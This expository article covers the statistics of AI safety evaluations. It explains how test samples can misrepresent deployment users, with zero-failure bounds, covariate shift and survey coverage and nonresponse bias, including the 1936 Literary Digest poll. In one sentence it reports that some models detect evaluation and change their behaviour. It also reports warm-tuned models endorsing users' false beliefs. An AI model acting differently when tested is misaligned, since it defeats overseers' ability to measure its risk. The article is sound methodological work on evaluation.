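# When Evaluation Samples Do Not Represent the People Who Use AI Systems

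## What an evaluation guarantees, and for whom

To evaluate an AI system, someone runs it on a collection of inputs, scores each output under a fixed rule and reports how often the system failed. AI developers publish such results before they release a new model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The failure rate describes the system on inputs like those in the test. If users send a different mixture, the rate they experience can be several times higher or lower. Pollsters and medical researchers have long dealt with versions of this problem. In machine learning, it falls under domain adaptation, the study of how to apply conclusions from one source of data to another.

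Some notation makes the problem exact. The target population, P, consists of the users, conversations or turns (single exchanges within a conversation) about which someone wants to make a claim. P also stands for how common each kind of input is among them. The evaluation distribution, Q, is the distribution from which the evaluator in fact drew the test inputs. Write h(x) for the probability that the system fails on input x. The failure rate under test, R_Q, and the failure rate in use, R_P, average the same function with different weights:

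R_Q = Σ Q(x) · h(x)

R_P = Σ P(x) · h(x)

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the difference between two such averages the adaptation error. Both averages must use the same scoring rule, because the rule defines what counts as a failure. Kaur points out that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find a higher failure rate in the same model on the same prompts.

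### An assistant with three groups of users

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 10,000 conversations from three groups of users, A, B and C. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Conversations in the test | Failures in the test | Failure rate | Share of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 40% |
| B | 1,500 | 45 | 3% | 35% |
| C | 500 | 40 | 8% | 25% |

The test finds 165 failures, a rate of 1.65%, with the usual 95% interval running from about 1.40% to 1.90%. In actual use the rate is 0.40 × 1% + 0.35 × 3% + 0.25 × 8% = 3.45%, more than twice the measured rate and well outside the interval. The assistant fails each group at the same rate as in the test, but Group C, which has the highest failure rate, makes up a quarter of the conversations in use instead of a twentieth and experiences 58% of the failures.

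A bigger test would not help. With a million conversations in the same 80/15/5 proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.63% to 1.67%, but the developer would still be estimating the wrong number. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states, "A benchmark score is not a deployment estimand", where an estimand is the quantity one sets out to estimate.

Evaluations can also go wrong in ways that need other remedies. Too few test items leave a wide interval around R_Q, and more testing of the same kind does narrow it. Grading errors can make the result wrong even if the test inputs match actual use perfectly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written for policymakers, says that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*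 that some models infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. The same request may then get one answer in a test and a different one in actual use.

### What a confidence bound covers

The interval of 1.40% to 1.90% extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed failure rate. For a failure rate s on n items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 0.127 percentage points here. This calculation makes sense for language models if, as Miller (2024) assumes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the test questions are independent random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The interval then estimates the average failure rate over that super-population. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with freshly drawn questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain that average.

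The super-population is Q, all the questions the evaluator's collection method would produce if it ran forever. It reflects actual users only if the evaluator drew the questions from them. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. But "similar" still means similar to the benchmark's questions, so even the wider interval doesn't account for a user population with different habits.

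Safety evaluations often find no failures at all, and there the standard formula breaks down: s = 0 gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. The replacement is easy to derive. If the true rate under test is p, the chance that n independent trials all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any rate above this p would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, so p is the 95% upper bound on R_Q. The bound is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Doctors have used this shortcut for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or had not yet seen a disaster with a procedure themselves.

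AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, has 520 items. If a model gives no harmful answers on it, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%, or about one in 174. The shortcut gives 0.58%. This result is informative, but weaker than "no harmful outputs" suggests. Kaur calculates that a model that does harm on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, pushing the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials respectively, provided the trials are independent and come from the operating distribution.

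Draws are independent when the selection and outcome of one carry no information about the next. Ten paraphrases of one harmful request are not independent, since a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses the textbook correction, in which n trials in clusters of size m, with correlation ρ inside each cluster, count as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With clusters of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to 274 independent ones, and the zero-failure bound rises to around 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation. The effect can be larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

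An evaluation can also count something other than what users receive. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that on 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts from this. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which would be more informative about the deployed product.

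### Why a clean test puts no ceiling on the rate in use

Suppose the test uses independent draws and a sound scoring rule, and the system fails none of the 520 prompts. R_Q is then below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur shows that R_P can still be almost anything. Let the system fail on every input in some region A and nowhere else, and let A be very rare in the test and very common in use. If A makes up 0.01% of Q and 90% of P, then R_Q is 0.01% and the system passes all 520 prompts with a probability of about 95%, yet it fails on 90% of users' inputs. The bound on R_Q is correct, but without an assumption that links P to Q, it places no upper limit on R_P.

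Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, put a size on the resulting error. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except in a region with a share of at most ε under test and at least δ in use, and let L be the difference in their expected loss inside that region. Whatever method an evaluator uses to estimate the risk in use from m independent test draws, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

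(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The second factor is the chance that no test input lands in the region. When none does, both models produce the same record, and the evaluator can only guess which model was tested. With ε = 0.01%, δ = 25%, L = 1 and 520 draws, the minimum error is about six percentage points. The evaluator can avoid this by sampling until an input lands in the region, but if the region makes up 0.1% of the test distribution, it takes about 3,000 draws to be 95% sure of getting at least one such input.

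This is a worst case over a pair of models built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often real systems resemble them. But the conditions behind it are ordinary. Srivastava gives the examples of a driverless car tested on very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region, and a language model whose test set contained hardly any toxic language, though some of its users write little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study with a similar pattern. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

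Many safety tests consist of prompts chosen for being difficult or adversarial, so developers can reasonably argue that R_Q overstates the risk to ordinary users. This may well be true for the failures the tests were designed to find. But R_Q is a ceiling on the overall risk only if every sort of failure that users run into is at least as common among the test prompts, and a set of jailbreak attempts contains few prompts from lonely people asking for reassurance about a bad plan. The claim that the test is harder than real life is an assumption linking P to Q, and it needs evidence. Kaur measured a separation between two adversarial benchmarks and ordinary chatbot traffic, but stressed that the same benchmarks might be much closer to the traffic of real attackers.

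### Assumptions that connect the test to actual use

The strongest link between test and use is exchangeability. Inputs are exchangeable if reordering them would leave their joint probability unchanged. If the test conversations were shuffled together with next month's real ones and the dates removed, nothing would indicate which set a given conversation came from. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. If test and use are exchangeable, R_Q equals R_P and the bounds above apply unchanged. The basic form of conformal risk control, a method that sets a system's threshold from calibration data, also relies on exchangeability.

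Testers often break exchangeability on purpose, and for good reasons. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for certifying AI controllers of industrial processes, searches for operating conditions close to the edge of failure because testers can learn the most there from a limited number of trials. It then calibrates on conditions drawn from the operating specification, since the points found by the search would overrepresent rare states of stress.

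Covariate shift is a weaker assumption. The mix of inputs may differ between test and use, but any given input fails equally often in both. The invented assistant fits this assumption because its failure rate for group C is 8% in both test and use, and only the group's share changes. The evaluator therefore has the right failure rates but has combined them in the wrong proportions, so the error can be corrected, at least in principle.

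Repair also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in actual use must have had some chance of being in the test. If the developer had tested only groups A and B, their known rates would contribute 1.45 percentage points to R_P, and the untested quarter of the population could add anything from 0 to 25 more. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give an example from hiring. Employers see the job performance mainly of the people they hired, so a hiring model's good score on past employees provides little evidence about the applicants whom the firm used to turn away. Some theorists require slightly less than full overlap. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumes that only a small part of the target lies outside the region that the source data cover.

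Describing conversations in more detail makes covariate shift more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. If evaluators describe each conversation in full, the failure rate for a given description is very likely the same in test and use, but almost no real conversation will have a counterpart in the test. Overlap is easy to get if they use only a single letter, A, B or C, but then the 8% failure rate for group C is only right in use if the C users in the test resemble C users at large. Volunteers for a test panel may well write clearer prompts than everyone else.

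When both assumptions hold, even a rough version of them is enough to bound the rate in use. Suppose the evaluator can defend the claim that no kind of input is more than five times as common in use as in the test. Then each term in the sum for R_P is at most five times the matching term for R_Q, so R_P is at most five times R_Q, and the 520 clean prompts bound the rate in use at about 2.9%.

That assumption is hard to defend. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that nobody can verify the assumption of equal conditional rates in practice, because the underlying distributions are unknown. Someone has to score at least some conversations from actual use to find out whether the failure rate for group C is really 8% there. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers the related task of training a predictor on one distribution for use on another. In one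 construction it describes, covariate shift holds and the two distributions are close by the chosen measure, but the trained predictor can still be wrong on more than half of the target inputs. This theorem does not transfer directly to estimating the failure rate of a finished system, but it is a reason to doubt that assuming covariate shift is a complete justification.

A rate that is correct for one population can be wrong for another. *RAW* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, to measure how much less likely users are to come back after a chatbot refuses a request. With the same fixed version of GPT-4o and the same interface, users were 7.6 percentage points less likely to return after a refusal in general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a pool that the collectors had enriched with risky requests. *RAW* therefore treats each figure as a snapshot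 of one operator's users and suggests measuring again every quarter or so.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks every study to specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. An honest statement about the invented assistant would be that it fails in 1.65% of conversations when 80% of them come from group A, 15% from group B and 5% from group C.

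## Choosing the target population and finding who is missing

To claim anything about actual use, the developer of the invented assistant has to decide which people the claim covers, then work out which of them are missing from the data. Survey researchers have faced both tasks since the 1930s, and most of their concepts apply to AI.

### Current users, future users or all adults

The claim could be about the people who use the assistant now, the people who will use it while the claim is still in force, or adults in general. These populations differ a lot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use them, compared with four in ten or fewer of those under 50.

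Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, makes the case for choosing current users as the target population. In June 2026 Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month. They were recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies. Because such a sample never matches its target exactly, researchers give more weight to underrepresented groups, usually to match the census profile of all adults. Zou argues that doing so here would "inject bias rather than remove it", because everyone in the sample uses AI and the weighting would give extra influence to demographic groups in which most people don't use it.

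Zou therefore had to estimate the makeup of the AI-user population, which no census records. Census data give the number of adults at each combination of age and education. Pew had published AI adoption rates separately by age and by education, so Zou fitted rates for the combinations that together reproduced both sets of figures. Zou then multiplied the number of adults in each combination by its fitted rate to estimate the number of AI users, and weighted the survey to match those estimates.

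To see how much the target matters, Zou used different weights to recalculate the shares of users whose main assistant is ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the share who worry about their data. On average, dropping the weights moved these four results by 0.6 percentage points, while weighting to all adults moved them by 3.6 points. Weighting to all adults lowered ChatGPT's share from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%. Some of this may be noise, since the all-adult weights leave an effective sample size of only about 620.

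The 3.6 points count as an error only if the target is current users. But the all-adult weights are also unsuitable when the target is all adults, because they make 70-year-olds who use AI stand in for those who don't. The result is a guess about a future in which everyone uses AI and newcomers behave like early adopters of the same age and education, rather than a measurement of the public.

The case for future users starts from how fast the user population is changing. Pew Research Center's tables for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) give the share of each age group that uses ChatGPT:

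| Year | All US adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew reworded the question in 2026, so the change since 2025 is less certain than the earlier ones. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that people aged 50 and over made up a little under a quarter of ChatGPT's adult American users in 2025 and nearly half of the growth in users over the following year. An evaluator who weighted a sample to match the users of early 2025 would have relied on a population profile that was already going out of date.

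Some people may also be absent because the product serves them badly. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users for their reasons, majorities cited lack of interest, possible inaccuracies, privacy concerns and not knowing how to use a chatbot. If an assistant works poorly for a group, few people in that group will use it, and an evaluator who weights to current users will give them little weight. The failure rate will then look low partly because the people the assistant fails have stayed away.

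Neither argument justifies extending the target population to all adults. About seven in ten non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to start using a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 5% thought it highly likely and 16% somewhat likely. If everyone in the last two groups started, the number of users would grow by about a fifth.

Suppose the invented assistant grows by a fifth, and that 20% of the newcomers' conversations belong to group A, 30% to B and 50% to C. The newcomers would see a failure rate of 5.1%, but the overall rate would rise only from 3.45% to about 3.7%. A single average mostly hides how much more often the assistant fails the newcomers, and it mixes a forecast of adoption with a measurement. It seems better to report the rate for current users alongside a separate rate for the people the developer expects to arrive.

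All adults can be the right target population for systems that people encounter without choosing to. Six in ten adults in the Pew survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. For any target population, evaluators also need to specify whether their claim is about people or conversations, since a few heavy users can account for a large share of the conversations.

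### From the target population to the people who answer

The total survey error framework is the standard way to list what can go wrong between a population and a published estimate. One half covers measurement problems, such as badly worded questions and untruthful answers, and the other covers representation. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, explains representation with four groups of people, starting with the target population. The frame population is everyone on the list the researcher can draw from. The sample population is everyone the researcher draws from that list and tries to reach, and the respondents are those who answer.

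People drop out at each step. Coverage error comes from missing people in the target population who are not on the list, sampling error from drawing some names rather than others, and nonresponse error from people who are drawn but do not answer. The margin of error that pollsters publish normally reflects only sampling error, as does the 1.40% to 1.90% interval for the invented assistant.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted the framework to data that people leave behind on online platforms. The frame is then the platform. Its operator can often analyse every record and so avoid sampling error, but the records still cover only people who joined that platform. The frame can also include accounts held by bots and businesses, which a developer studying human users has to filter out.

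Researchers lose more people when they search the records by keyword. Sen and colleagues give the example of a study that collects posts about the US president by keyword and misses teenagers, who use other words for him. Similarly, an evaluator who searches chat logs for medical terms will more readily find patients who know the name of their condition than those who describe where it hurts.

### People outside the frame

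A developer's logs may omit whole products, such as plans that employers and schools pay for, because the customer may not allow the developer to study them. In Zou's survey, 20% of Microsoft Copilot users had such a plan, compared with 7% of ChatGPT users. Leaving out these accounts would therefore remove a much larger share of Copilot's users than of ChatGPT's, and many of the lost conversations would be about work.

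The resulting error is easy to calculate if one knows two things. Let m be the share of the target population that the frame misses, and let R_cov and R_miss be the failure rates among covered and missing units. The rate for the whole population is the weighted average of the two:

R_P = (1 − m) · R_cov + m · R_miss

Subtracting this from R_cov gives the coverage bias:

R_cov − R_P = m · (R_cov − R_miss)

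Suppose everyone in group C reaches the invented assistant through a partner company's app, and the developer's logs do not include that app. Then m is 25%. The assistant fails in 1.93% of conversations with groups A and B combined and in 8% of those with group C, so the bias is 0.25 × (1.93 − 8) = −1.52 percentage points. The developer would report 1.93% when the true figure is 3.45%. If the logs miss only half of group C, the bias shrinks to −0.65 points, because fewer people are missing and the covered population now includes some of group C's conversations, which fail more often.

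The bias is a product, so a large gap in coverage causes none if the missing people are like the rest. But the logs contain no information about R_miss. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), describing Meta's *balance* software for weighting biased samples, give the example of a researcher who wants to learn about North America but surveys only people in the United States. Weighting cannot make that sample represent Canadians, however much the researcher knows about the respondents. To estimate R_miss, the developer would need at least a small sample of conversations from the partner's app.

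Evaluations that recruit their own testers have sampling frames too. Public ranking sites invite visitors to send a prompt to two AI models and vote for the better answer, so their frame is the people who have heard of the site and choose to visit it. For a paid panel, the frame is the panel's members.

### People inside the frame who yield no data

Most users never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Some refuse to let the developer use their conversations, and some stop using the product. In survey terms, these are all nonresponse, and the same formula applies to all three.

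Give each unit i in the frame an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not, and a response propensity rᵢ, the probability that the unit yields data. Write ȳ and r̄ for their averages over all N units. In a large population, the failure rate among the units that yield data is close to Σ rᵢyᵢ / Σ rᵢ. Its distance from the true rate is

Σ rᵢyᵢ / Σ rᵢ − ȳ = Σ rᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ rᵢ

The deviations yᵢ − ȳ add up to zero, so subtracting the constant r̄ from every rᵢ leaves the numerator unchanged. Dividing top and bottom by N then gives

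nonresponse bias = Cov(r, y) / r̄

The numerator is the covariance between the propensity to respond and the outcome. It is positive if failures are more likely than successes to show up in the data, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated. (The data defect correlation is a rescaled version of the same idea.)

Suppose the invented assistant fails in 3,450 of 100,000 conversations. Users rate 10% of the failed conversations and 2% of the others, because annoyed people are more likely to press a button. If the developer scores only the rated conversations, it will find 345 failures among 2,276, a rate of 15.2%, which is more than four times the true 3.45%. The formula gives the same gap of 11.7 percentage points. The mean propensity is 2.276%, the covariance is 0.0345 × 0.9655 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.00266, and dividing the covariance by the mean propensity gives 0.117.

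Withheld consent can bias a sample in the opposite direction. Zou counted how many of five privacy measures each person used: temporary chats, deleting the history, memory controls, using the assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan because of its privacy terms. Several of these may keep a conversation out of a research log. People used more of them if they knew whether their assistant trained on their conversations, if they were younger or better educated, and if they brought more sensitive tasks to it. A log restricted to users who allow everything would then contain too few sensitive conversations, where developers worry about failures. But all the characteristics in Zou's model, including attitudes, explained only 18% of the variation in privacy behaviour, so a developer could not use account profiles to account for most of the difference between people who withhold data and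 people who don't.

Users who leave are harder to notice because they were once in the data. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter on US social surveys, treats the loss of participants between rounds of a long-running study as a form of nonresponse. Chatbot users leave for reasons related to the outcome being measured. *RAW* found that people were less likely to come back after a refusal, so a log of last month's conversations underrepresents people whom the assistant had earlier refused. The earlier records of those who left remain, however. As *Nonresponse Bias* points out for surveys, an analyst can use such records to compare those who left with those who stayed and adjust for the difference.

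### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The most famous polling failure in American history involved both coverage and nonresponse, and researchers have been able to estimate how much each contributed.

The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran postal polls before presidential elections and correctly named the winner in 1920, 1924, 1928 and 1932. In 1936 it posted ballots to about 10 million people, mostly from telephone directories and car registration lists, and about 2.4 million came back. The final count, which the website History Matters reproduces, was 1,293,669 for the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The *Digest* predicted that Landon would win 370 electoral votes, but he won eight. Counting only votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 42.9% in the poll and 62.5% in the election, a difference of 19.6 percentage points.

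George Gallup and other rival pollsters blamed the failure of the Literary Digest poll on its coverage. They argued that people who owned telephones and cars during the Depression were well off, and that well-off people voted Republican. This explanation entered the textbooks. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with data from a May 1937 survey by Gallup's organisation. The survey had asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had sent it back. After weighting the answers to match the election result, Lusinchi found that 53.9% of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt. Landon led only among those who had both.

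Lusinchi then estimated that 56.6% of the people on the Digest's mailing list would have voted for Roosevelt, so the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone had returned a ballot. The list accounts for 5.9 points of the error (62.5 − 56.6) and nonresponse for the other 13.7 (56.6 − 42.9).

Both formulas can be checked against these numbers. About 18% of the Roosevelt supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with 31% of the Landon supporters. With Roosevelt at 56.6% of the list and an overall return rate of 23.8%, the covariance divided by the mean propensity is −13.7 points. The list also missed at least 78% of the 45.6 million people who voted, even if every name on it was a voter's. At 78%, a coverage error of 5.9 points implies that about 64% of the missing voters supported Roosevelt, fairly close to the 56.6% on the list. The Digest's coverage error was therefore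 smaller than its nonresponse error, even though the list missed most voters.

This split is less precise than it looks. It is based on 764 people who remembered receiving a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, though the actual return rate was 24%. Lusinchi had to correct for this, but had no direct information for correcting the nonrespondents' answers. Peverill Squire, who analysed the same Gallup survey in 1988 without weighting it, attributed about 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse, but agreed that Roosevelt would have led if everyone had returned their ballots.

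Better evidence for Lusinchi's side comes from the Digest itself. After the election, its editors defended their lists by saying that in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown they had sent ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters and got the same results as in the country as a whole. In Chicago only one in five replied. If a poll that sends ballots to every registered voter in a city still goes wrong, the list can hardly be the main cause.

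The magazine had also had a warning in its earlier forecasts, which Chance, Kerr and Palmer compared with the results in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. In 1928 the poll put the Republican share at 63.3%, when the real share was 58.2%, and it overestimated the Republican share in every state. This caused little concern because the Republican won by a wide margin and the Digest had predicted his win. AI evaluations can give similar false comfort, because a test can rank two models correctly year after year and still be badly wrong about how often either fails.

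### Why a high response rate guarantees little

A developer's sample can be biased even when most users consent, and the Digest's 24% response rate does not by itself explain its mistake. Survey researchers long believed that a high response rate largely protected against bias. US government guidelines still require an analysis of nonresponse bias when an agency expects fewer than 80% of people to respond.

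Robert Groves and colleagues collected studies in which researchers could learn something about the people who had not answered, and so estimate nonresponse bias directly. The National Research Council summarises the results. The largest compilation, by Groves and Emilia Peytcheva in 2008, covered 59 such studies and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. A 2006 analysis by Groves and colleagues had suggested the same.

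Comparisons in the National Research Council's chapter show that response rate is only loosely connected to nonresponse bias. One team asked the same questions in a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. Yet a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% below that of the national census.

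This follows from the formula. If every rᵢ doubles, the covariance and the mean both double, so the bias doesn't change. In the invented example, getting users to rate 20% of failed conversations and 4% of the others would give the developer twice as many ratings and the same wrong failure rate, 15.2%. A pop-up that mostly reaches annoyed users could increase the bias. If users rated 30% of failed conversations and 4% of the others, the number of ratings would again roughly double, but the measured failure rate would rise to 21.1%. The National Research Council mentions real surveys in which extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may have increased the bias.

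If the developer uses only conversations that come with consent, and the consent rates are 90% in group A, 80% in group B and 50% in group C, it can use 76.5% of conversations overall. It then finds a failure rate of 2.9%, about 0.6 points too low. If the developer instead draws 2% of all conversations at random and scores every conversation drawn, the estimate has sampling error but no nonresponse bias. A low response rate makes a large bias possible, since r̄ is in the denominator, but the size of the bias depends on why people are missing.

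The reason people are missing also determines whether the bias can be corrected. If consent depends only on a user's group, and the groups are known, weighting by group is enough. The National Research Council describes an adult education survey that women were more likely to answer than men, where weighting by sex solved the problem. Weighting by age, sex or education does not remove the bias in surveys of volunteering, because people who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys even within demographic groups. The Pew Research Center found similar errors in telephone polls with low response rates, which overstated participation in sports and recreation organisations by about 16 points but estimated party affiliation well.

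Thumbs-down ratings have the same problem as surveys that rely on volunteers, because the decision to rate depends on the failure itself. In surveys, the surest remedy is to contact a random sample of the nonrespondents again, but this is expensive and works only if most of them answer. A chatbot developer can often do the equivalent cheaply by having evaluators score a random sample of a few hundred unrated conversations, which are still in the log. This does not help with users who withheld consent, because the developer has promised not to read their conversations.

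### How paid testers differ from ordinary users

Zou's survey allows a rare comparison between a paid online panel and the AI users it is meant to represent. Of the 1,999 respondents, 59% were aged 25 to 44 and 72 (3.6%) were 65 or older. By a rough calculation from Pew's figures, about a tenth of ChatGPT's adult American users are 65 or older.

Age affects what people ask for. With each decade of age, the share of users who use an assistant for coding falls by 4.1 percentage points and the share who use it for work or study falls by 5.7 points, while looking up information becomes slightly more common. A panel that is younger than the user population will therefore submit too many coding tasks. Engineers who write test prompts for their own product are probably even less representative, because 60% of AI users in the information industry use it for coding, compared with 29% in other industries.

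Weighting can restore the right proportion of older people, but the 72 in the sample must then represent all the others. With so few, Zou could only estimate the share of older people who use AI for companionship at 28%, give or take 11 points. Weighting also assumes that people over 65 who take online surveys for money use AI much as other people over 65 do.

There is reason to doubt that. In the Pew survey, about a quarter of all adults used Gemini and about half used any chatbot, so roughly half of chatbot users used Gemini. In Zou's panel the figure was 77%, even after weighting by age and education. Pew's numbers imply that at most about a fifth of chatbot users used Claude, whereas Zou found 34%. The surveys were four months apart, so some of the gap may come from real growth, and their questions were worded differently. But Zou asked only about the past month, which should make Zou's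 numbers lower. More likely, people who take online studies for money try more AI products than other people of the same age and education, and have more practice with all of them.

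## Why a very large sample can still be wrong

Millions of logged conversations can still give a wrong estimate of how often an AI system fails if some users are missing from the data. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for this kind of error. The error depends much less on the number of records than on whether failures are more or less likely than successes to be recorded.

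### The error as a product of three factors

The nonresponse formula in the previous section, Cov(r, y)/r̄, uses each unit's probability of yielding data, while Meng's identity uses what actually happened. Let r now be 1 if a unit is in the data and 0 if it is not. Its average is then f, the share of all N units that are in the data, and the formula gives the exact error of the measured failure rate:

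error = Cov(r, y)/f

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since r is always 0 or 1 and averages f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Write σ for the standard deviation of y, and ρ for the correlation between r and y:

error = ρ · √(f(1 − f)) · σ / f = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends on the quantity of data and falls to zero when the data cover everyone. The last factor, σ, measures how much outcomes vary, and for a failure rate p it equals √(p(1 − p)).

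Because the identity is only algebra, it holds for random samples, volunteers and server logs alike. It assumes only that the recorded values are accurate. If an automatic grader marks harmless answers as failures, the measured rate has a further error that the identity does not include.

In the earlier example, where users rated 2,276 of 100,000 conversations, ρ is 0.098, the quantity factor is 6.55 and σ is 0.183. Their product is 0.117, the same gap as before.

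To express such an error as an effective sample size, ask how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error. For a sample of n units from a much larger population, that error is about σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

σ²/n_eff = ρ² · (1 − f)/f · σ², so n_eff = f/(1 − f) · 1/ρ²

By this measure the 2,276 ratings are worth between two and three conversations picked at random. (Survey researchers also compute an effective sample size from unequal weights, but as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, that version reflects added variance and ignores selection bias.)

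The number of records, n, appears in the formula only through the share f. A random sample of 1,000 is still about as good for a large country as for a small one, because random selection makes ρ tiny. Its average square is 1/(N − 1), so ρ shrinks as the population grows. When people's own habits determine who is in the data, ρ need not shrink. The error is √(N − 1) · ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so for a given ρ this multiple grows with the population.

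### What 2.3 million poll responses were worth

Pollsters published as many as 50 polls in a single day before the 2016 US presidential election. Meng guessed, very roughly, that all the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To find ρ, Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, and compared the answers of respondents who had voted, according to public records, with the official result in each state. For support for Donald Trump, ρ averaged about −0.005. The effective sample size of the combined polls is then

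n_eff = (0.01/0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 404

The usual formula gives a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points for 2.3 million responses. A random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points.

In a tied race with a 1% response rate, a correlation of only −0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The polls would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. In a true random sample from a population this size, the correlation would typically be around 0.00005, a hundred times smaller.

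The 2.3 million is a guess, and Meng took the correlation from one survey's unweighted answers. Pollsters usually weight theirs, so the published polls may have been worth more than 400 responses. The evidence from the survey itself is firmer. If Trump's supporters were reluctant to respond everywhere, the error in standard-error units should grow with the square root of a state's number of voters, a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic axes. Meng estimated a slope of 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09. For Hillary Clinton the slope was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16, consistent with no bias, and her ρ was centred on zero. The same survey was badly biased for Trump's share but not noticeably for Clinton's. Likewise, a chat log could be representative for factual errors but not for bad medical advice.

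The problem persisted in the survey's 2024 round, which Chooi (2026) analysed in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*. The organisers had matched 60,000 respondents to the US adult population on traits such as gender and race, but ρ for Trump among confirmed voters was still −0.0030. Using all respondents, Chooi calculated an effective sample size of 12 to 27 for every state. California's 4,035 respondents gave an effective sample size of 13, and Wyoming's 88 gave 17. These figures appear to use one average correlation for all states, so they illustrate the formula more than they test it. Chooi also calculated that an effective sample of 1,000 in Pennsylvania would require about 130,000 respondents, more than twice as many as the whole national survey had.

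### Chat logs from users who consent

Suppose that half of an assistant's conversations come from users who allow the developer to study their data, that the assistant fails in 1% of all conversations, and that ρ is 0.05. Then √((1 − f)/f) is 1 and σ is 0.0995, so the error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.0995, or about half a percentage point, and the failure rate in the log is about 1.5%.

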